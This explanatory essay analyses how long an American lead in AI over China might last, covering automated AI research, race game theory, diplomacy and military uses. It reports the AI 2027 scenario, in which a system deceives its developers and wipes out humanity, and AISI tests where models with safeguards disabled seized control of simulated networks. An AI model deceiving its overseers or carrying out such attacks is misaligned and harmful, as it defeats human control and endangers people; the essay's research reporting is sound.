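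Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival needs a year to find that many, so the lead is one year. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival finds those 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead. It could build up that many if its own discoveries caused the speed-up. But if 90% of its progress comes from discoveries anyone can use, the rival speeds up almost as much, and the lead shrinks to a fraction of its former length. Kokotajlo still thought a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage if a large share of the important research, perhaps 30%, took place inside one company.

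His correction brings him closer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who argued that a slow takeoff would probably leave several powers standing because competitors would have time to catch up. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that some writers go further and expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The United States and China are now somewhere between the two extremes. American companies keep many of their methods secret, but they sell access to their models, and Chinese engineers can use those models and train on their outputs.

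### More chips, more researchers

An advantage in compute works the other way and can lengthen the lead. Ord describes a model by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and three co-authors, in which AI can do research as well as people can. It starts from a standard equation for the growth of knowledge:

dA/dt = δN^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI systems, N is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate each other's results. The exponent β is greater than 0, because the easy ideas go first. If AI does all the research, N equals compute, C, multiplied by efficiency, and the equation becomes

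dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier equation for accelerating growth, with e = λ − β. If λ is greater than β, the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates without any new chips, which is called a software-only intelligence explosion.

Compute also appears in the equation directly, so a country with more of it progresses faster. With the sevenfold advantage that Dan Wang estimates, and a λ of 0.5, American research would run √7, or about 2.6, times as fast at the same level of efficiency. Suppose the United States needs a year to get from automated research to superintelligence. China starts six months later and needs almost 32 months, so it arrives in month 38, and the lead grows from six months to 26. The value of λ is only illustrative, and the example assumes that China copies nothing and that the United States devotes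 all its extra chips to research, when in practice customers use many of them.

Money can reinforce this advantage, because a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. RAND models this kind of compounding for whole economies.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The evidence is recent and hard to interpret. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a split between observers who expect automated research to bring rapid acceleration and others who see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

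Since then, AI has taken over much more of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, meaning it did large parts of a task under close human direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

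The index is a rough measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude rate how automated they were. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, and that laboratories have no standard method for measuring this.

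Even a perfect index would not measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, 90% of the work would have to take no time. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people there now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

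Staff surveys measure speed more directly but are not very reliable. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its staff survey was weak evidence because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI automates all of it. This matters for the lead because such a speed-up would widen the capability gap even if people still did part of the work.

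Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: the improvement in algorithms from extra research effort, the gain in capability from better algorithms, and the extra research effort that a more capable AI provides. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than one. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is about 1. The second is about 6.5 on the capability scale they use, the ECI. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, Anthropic's research would have had to become about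 15% more productive when its staff switched from Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity actually rises by at most 9% for each point a model gains. In February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them four times as productive. Claude gained about 16 points over the same period, so the increase works out to 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4% a point over 16 points. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to meet the threshold.

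The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but the paper also cites an estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. An estimate of 2.5 times would raise it to 18%. The calculation makes it unlikely, but still possible, that AI progress is already feeding on itself.

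The feedback is also getting stronger. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used by AI systems writing code internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its own researchers. Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because it sees no flattening in the trend so far. This is weak evidence about the next few years, because an S-curve also shows no flattening in its early stages.

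If the feedback does cross the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the compute needed for that step, the spurt ends once the whole process is twice as efficient. The leader would reach that doubling six months before the follower, who would then catch up, as on the S-curve.

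### Do more AI researchers help without more chips?

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. A laboratory that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips, so most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to test their ideas.

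How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. More careful researchers could run fewer and smaller tests, or predict more of the results in advance. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper with others, had earlier tried to measure this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and compute, but their results were inconclusive. The paper suggests an expensive experiment in which laboratories would give teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the chips.

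Another version of the objection is that better algorithms may themselves depend on more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements of recent years work much better in large models than in small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until the laboratory had enough compute for it, and automated research would produce ideas that had to wait for new data centres. A possible reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on more compute, though nobody knows whether such algorithms exist.

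A shortage of compute would slow an intelligence explosion, but it could also make the American lead more durable. Once Chinese laboratories know how an algorithm works, they can copy it quickly, but they cannot copy a data centre this way. If progress depended mainly on chips, the lead would last about as long as the American advantage in chips, and the capability gap would widen only as fast as the United States could build data centres.

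## How do two nearly tied rivals behave?

How long a lead lasts also depends on how the two sides behave, and a close race changes their behaviour. A country that is only weeks ahead may lose first place if it tests its systems thoroughly before using them, whereas a country that is years ahead has time to do so. In a close race, each side therefore has a reason to speed up and cut safety work, even if both would prefer a slower and safer race. Safety work means anything that delays an AI system but makes it less likely to cause a disaster, such as testing it for dangerous behaviour or working out how to keep it under human control.

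### Spending a lead on safety

If the United States is six months ahead and spends four months on safety before it builds superintelligence, it still builds it two months before China. If it were only one month ahead, the same four months of work would put it three months behind.

Even a six-month lead may leave the United States less than six months for safety work, because China's lag includes the time China spends on its own safety work. If Chinese laboratories had planned three months of tests and then cancelled them, the American lead would fall to three months, and the United States would lose first place if it spent four months on safety work. The leader also has to guess how far ahead it is. Recent estimates range from four to nine months, so a government that insists on arriving first can only plan on four.

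Months spent on safety also reduce the capability gap. If capability doubles every month, spending four months of a six-month lead on safety shrinks the gap from 64-fold to fourfold. If the leading state needs the whole gap to overpower China, it can't use any of its lead for safety.

American AI companies also race each other, and one that stopped for four months would probably fall behind the others long before China caught up. The United States can therefore use its lead for safety only if its companies slow down together or the government makes them.

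### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

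A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, where s is the leader's safety level. Losing is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Overtaking therefore pays whenever s × e is greater than Δ, and the leader can prevent it by lowering its own safety level to

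s = Δ/e

If the capability gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e, the leader can be completely safe. With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.1 gives 90%. The more capable team wins in both cases, as it would have if neither team had cut corners, so the race only makes the winner's AI more dangerous.

The table applies the paper's formulas to three races, with μ set at 1.5. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

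| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability, because a team that cannot tell whether a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners. When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

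The United States and China are fairly close to the last column, since public evaluators report on important Chinese models within weeks. In this model, measuring a small gap accurately adds to the danger. But the percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that every team knows this. In a real race, one side may cut safety work because it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

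### When does restraint pay?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two countries would choose to hold back. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other has picked. One of them is certain to build AGI, and the first to do so receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

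Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, x is 20% and the harm is 10. The expected payoffs, with the American one first, are:

| | China is cautious | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is cautious** | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| **United States accelerates** | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

If China is cautious, the United States gets 78 by accelerating and 70 by holding back. If China accelerates, the choice is between 60 and 42. Accelerating is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both accelerate and get 60 when they could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

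(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the gain from being the only one to accelerate, here 0.3 × 60, or 18.

If the harm is 30 instead of 10, accelerating alone brings 58, less than the 70 from joint caution, so neither country wants to accelerate first. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will do so too, because it then gets 40 by accelerating and 22 by staying cautious. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Joint caution and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other.

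A close race makes acceleration more tempting because a small burst of speed may decide who wins. If a cautious country had no chance against an accelerating one (x = 0), the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 18 to 30. If acceleration barely helped and x were 45%, the gain would be only 3, and joint caution would be stable even with a harm of 10.

In the model, a country has no reason to hold back once its rival has accelerated, however terrible the harm, because c stays the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change. The assumption matters because, in the example, a country's best response to a racing rival would be to stay cautious if its own acceleration added more than 18 to the harm.

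Countries can also change course, so the report includes a version played in rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose they earn 3 each per round if both are cautious and 2 each if both race, while a country that races alone earns 4. They agree to be cautious, and if either one cheats, both race from then on. With the harm back at 10, the totals depend on how soon AGI is likely to come:

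| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 82 |
| 90% | 70 | 77 |

Restraint is easiest to maintain when AGI is far off and hardest just before it arrives. It also fails if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither would lose anything by cheating in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. The threat of a race deters cheating only if each country can tell whether the other has cheated. The RAND team therefore strongly emphasizes verification, meaning ways to check what the other side is doing.

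This need not conflict with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two papers are about different kinds of knowledge. A country that knows how capable its rival is can judge how hard it has to race, whereas knowing that the rival is keeping an agreement gives it a reason not to race at all. It may be hard to provide one kind of knowledge without the other, since inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory has slowed down will probably also learn how far it has got.

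A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Adding AGI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repetition can make cooperation possible in the earlier report but not in this one, so it's not safe to assume that rivals who deal with each other year after year will learn to hold back. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others and systems that pursue their own goals. In both RAND studies, restraint therefore depends on how large the shared danger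 is.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the case for racing to superintelligence is sound, the race must be very dangerous. For the sake of argument, they accept race advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

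If superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a reason to risk war to stop the project. If it could defeat a great power's armed forces, it could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control. A government or company that controlled such a system would also have unprecedented power at home, and Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would probably not survive this. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if capability rose extremely fast, because otherwise other states could keep up, and that control is hardest to keep when progress is very fast.

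Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer joint restraint to racing and race only if they think others will. This is the coordination game from the RAND report, but RAND treats the prize and the harm as independent, while Katzke and Futerman argue that a bigger prize brings a bigger harm. Their claim counters the common argument that the prize is too large to pass up.

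RAND's inequality gives the amount of harm that Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. With x at 20%, joint caution is stable if the expected harm is more than 0.3 times the difference between coming first and coming second. If a disaster would be exactly as bad for a country as coming second instead of first, acceleration would have to raise the probability of disaster by more than 30 percentage points. If a disaster would be ten times as bad, anything more than 3 points would be enough. So the disagreement is partly about how bad it would be to lose. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction can accept every step of *The Manhattan Trap* and still want to race, unless the added risk is very high. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they do not settle the disagreement.

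They propose a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. They think inspectors could recognise such a project because it would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. This has become harder to believe since 2024. Claude, the model that now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, belongs to the same family of models that Anthropic sells to customers. Inspectors would have to judge what a data centre was being used for, because its existence alone would not be evidence of a violation.

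Katzke and Futerman also point out that a rival has less reason to attack if it believes it can still win. A small lead may therefore be less likely than a large one to frighten the follower into desperate measures, but it gives the leader less time for safety work.

### A scenario and an exercise

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a near tie in which a fictional American company is a few months ahead of a Chinese rival that has stolen one of its models. The company then finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, largely because China is so close, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down and replaces the system with one that people can supervise, and the United States still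 gets to superintelligence first.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that put similar choices to real people. Participants advised the president of the United States, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked for government support.

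The participants struggled to judge whether either claim was true. They also disagreed about how to respond, depending on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

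In the terms of RAND's model, the participants in Two Moonshots disagreed about the sizes of A − B and c. The exercise suggests that advisers given the same facts would not agree on which game they were playing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, but the participants saw them differently even within one imaginary government.

Rich Girven of RAND calls the exercises a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. That description is fair, but neither the exercises nor *AI 2027* is evidence of what will happen. *AI 2027* sets the size of the lead and both endings in advance. Two Moonshots assumes that China starts a crash programme, so the exercise cannot show whether China would start one.

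### Is China in the same race?

China's published policy does not describe a race to superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, is a plan to use AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its main targets are for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Graylin, who spent 35 years building American companies' technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the two countries have different goals. Washington is pursuing AGI, while Chinese companies are spreading good-enough models as widely as they can. By his figures, ByteDance's chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. He also notes that after the United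 States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. A government that believed a few months could decide its survival would probably have let its laboratories buy every chip they could get, although Beijing may also have wanted to protect its own chip makers.

Others share some of his doubts. Panellists in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) said American strategy had to account for China but warned against picturing a simple or symmetric race. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about spreading them, a difference their model leaves out.

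Chinese companies are competing at the frontier, whatever the government's plans are. Moonshot built the largest open-weight model in the world, which is more than hospital chatbots require. Graylin describes these companies as commercial rivals that compete with one another far more than they coordinate against the United States, but he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. China could therefore join a race later, with laboratories that are already only months behind. The government also would not disclose a secret military programme in a published plan for using AI in industry. The public evidence supports the view that China's government is not now organising a race to superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if it saw the United States about to get there.

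Graylin thinks the better model is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin compares the United States, which is pursuing superintelligence, to that lone hunter, and China to a hunter who catches hares. He therefore assumes that one country can't build superintelligence alone, which is what people who expect a decisive lead dispute. His stronger point is that the two governments can observe and talk to each other, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma.

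If RAND's coordination game is the right model, a mistake about China's intentions could start a race. The United States might accelerate because it wrongly believed that China was racing, and that would give China a good reason to race.

### Attempts to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who two years earlier had wanted democracies to gain military superiority through AI, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That step was the easiest of the three, because a company can let evaluators in without falling behind its competitors. Coordinating the pace is the step that would let American companies use a shared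 lead to work on safety.

President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the lead. After a three-day summit with Xi Jinping later that month, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most measurements. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that far ahead would be safer. A large lead gives the leader room for safety work, but it must still choose to do that work. Trump treated the lead as something to protect and said he did not want to open up American AI to China.

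At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, but neither promised to slow down. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

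The next exchange between the United States and China on AI was due at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use it to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. On the eve of the summit, it was still unclear who would staff that line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

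These plans could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Shared testing methods might also bring the two governments closer to a common view of the dangers, which is a condition for restraint in both RAND studies. But a warning line carries only what a government chooses to report, so neither country could use it to check whether the other had secretly sped up.

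## What could a state do with six months of superintelligence?

Suppose neither country slows down, and the United States builds superintelligence six months before China. It could immediately start on anything that needs only computers, such as breaking into networks, analysing intelligence and planning operations. New weapons would take longer, because manufacturing them and training soldiers to use them usually takes years. Superintelligence could shorten that time, but cutting it to a few months would probably require factories that run almost without people.

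### From a design to a working force

A new weapon has to go through six steps, which often overlap. The table gives a real example of each.

| Step | Example | Time taken | What superintelligent AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | F-35 fighter, from contract to first flight | 5 years | Most of the engineering, but less of the work of building a prototype |
| Testing | F-35, from first flight to the end of development flights | 11 years | Simulation could replace many of the roughly 9,000 flights, but not all |
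| Production | US output of 155 mm artillery shells, from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to 40,000 | 2½ years | Planning and purchasing, but little of the time for new buildings and machines |
| Fielding | 31 Abrams tanks, from the American promise to Ukraine to the first arrivals | 8 months | Paperwork and logistics, but not repairs or shipping |
| Training | An American fighter pilot, from first lessons to a combat squadron | About 2 years | All of it, if AI flies the aircraft |
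| Doctrine | British tanks, from their first battle in 1916 to their first massed attack | 14 months | Simulated battles could suggest tactics, but troops would have to practise them |

Design would speed up most, because it is mostly thinking and calculation. Physical tests have a minimum length. An engine that has to run for 2,000 hours needs about twelve weeks of testing, however clever its designer is. Production depends on machine tools, skilled workers and materials, and most of those come from other factories that have their own limits.

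The F-35 is unusually complicated, and simpler weapons take much less time to develop. The Predator drone, which grew out of an earlier drone, went from contract to first flight in six months in 1994 and was flying over Bosnia a year later. Even if AI had eliminated the first six months, the Predator would still have needed the other twelve. In 1991, American engineers produced a bomb that could reach deep Iraqi bunkers in about four weeks, because they could make its casing from old artillery barrels. A state with superintelligence could therefore probably build some new weapons within six months, in small numbers and from parts already in stock. A national missile defence would take much longer because, even with a perfect design, it would need large numbers of interceptors, launchers and sensors.

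Improving the software in existing weapons would be quicker, but the most capable models run in data centres. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut, and that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud. A superintelligence might avoid this problem by writing small programs for the chips that drones already carry, but the army would still have to test the programs and trust them.

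The same slowness makes it hard to replace equipment that a rival has learned to defeat. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, but the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines the US Navy has planned has not yet gone on its first deployment.

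### Does slow absorption cancel the lead?

The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of three to six months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and connections to older systems that weren't designed for AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well it absorbs the technology, and that an army unable to do so can't benefit from AI, however much is available.

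A government may not control the best model in its own country. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the American government's classified networks, but it refused to drop its restrictions on using them for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A similar dispute over the first superintelligence could use up much of a six-month lead.

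Slow absorption does not by itself cancel a lead. If each country needs 36 months to turn a new model into a working force, the leader's force will still be ready six months before the follower's. The follower catches up only if it does this faster, for example in 30 months. Estes likewise says that a three-month gap can disappear if the other side is better at putting AI to use.

The delay matters more because it gives the rival time to prepare. By the time the leader's new force is ready in month 36, the rival will have had its own superintelligence for 30 months and could have used it to design defences. Most new hardware will therefore arrive after the six months in which only the leader has superintelligence. An attack within those six months has to rely mainly on software and on weapons the leader already has.

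### Cyber attack

Cyber attack is the fastest use, since an attacker can copy a program thousands of times and send it anywhere within seconds. The best public evidence of what AI can do in such attacks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models on simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten.

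AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company with sensitive research. It has three separately administered networks and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research network without being told how. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 23. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in July, failed every time.

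AISI's cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts.

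Progress has also been speeding up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models AISI tested beat both trends. At the February rate, a model six months ahead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival could.

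Zero Energy was easier than a real target in several ways. Zorz lists three main ones: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automatic protection but no security team, and one Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results do not show that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, and AISI considers the results a lower bound.

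Disabling a state would be a much larger task than taking over one company's network. A state has thousands of networks, built by different people at different times, and an attacker would have to disable many of them at once to paralyse it. The danger depends heavily on how much those networks have in common. Suppose the plan requires 20 electricity control centres to fail on the same night, and the attacker has a 90% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the plan works 12% of the time. If all 20 centres run the same flawed software, finding one flaw might give the attacker access to them all, and the chance could be close to 90%.

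The damage from a cyberattack also has to last. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that Russia has had every reason since then to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine and still has not disabled the country. He adds that even AGI would have no reliable way to reach computers that are physically disconnected from other networks. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, did reach isolated computers by USB drive, but that took years of preparation and people to carry it in.

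Russia's failure is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since a superintelligence might find flaws faster than any team could repair them. The outcome would depend partly on the defender's own AI. A follower six months behind could find and fix many of the same flaws as the leader's system, particularly if it started before the attack. Nobody yet knows whether better AI will help attackers or defenders more.

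A cyber attack is most useful when armed forces are ready to exploit the confusion. Disabling an enemy's radar for six hours, for example, matters much more if aircraft are already on their way. Cyber superiority could therefore make the leading state's existing forces much more effective for a short time, even if it could not win a war on its own.

### Intelligence, planning and persuasion

A superintelligence could study every intercepted message and satellite image a state has, and might work out secrets that nobody had leaked. Pruet and colleagues distinguish between secrets about people and secrets about the physical world. AI might infer the first kind, such as a cabinet's war plans, from patterns in behaviour. It might rediscover the second kind, such as a method of breaking codes, from scratch. Academics did this with public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without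 first sharing a key, years after British intelligence had discovered it and kept it secret.

The value of better planning is harder to judge. Weisiger argues that even a perfect strategist would often lose, because opponents can make themselves unpredictable. Suppose a general has one reserve force and tosses a coin to decide whether to guard the north or the south. An attacker will run into the reserve half the time, however intelligent it is. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. AGI might find the plan with the best chance of success, but that plan could still fail.

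This argument works only if the defender can keep the result of the coin toss secret. If a superintelligence could use its skills in intelligence and cyber operations to read the general's orders, it would know where the reserve was and could plan much better. The defender could still spread its forces out and prepare positions in depth. Weisiger thinks that an attacker would suffer heavy losses on even the easiest route through a well-prepared defence.

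He also doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and he expects people who suspect AI propaganda to resist more stubbornly. His argument is reasonable for whole populations but much less reassuring for individuals. A state might gain a lot by persuading just a few people, such as an engineer with access to an isolated network.

### How many levels ahead is enough?

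Even in these fields, the leader would face a rival whose AI was only six months behind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether such a lead would be decisive. They number AI capability levels CL-1, CL-2, CL-3 and so on. Supporters of a race seem to imagine some level N at which a state has a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N − 1. If progress is continuous, there may be no such level. A state with CL-30 might be able to dominate one with CL-15, but not one with CL-29.

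If each level is a doubling in capability, a six-month lead is worth one and a half levels when capability doubles every four months, and six levels when it doubles every month. For the same lead to be worth 15 levels, the leader's capability would have to double about every twelve days. Fifteen is only an illustration, and nobody knows how many levels a decisive advantage would take.

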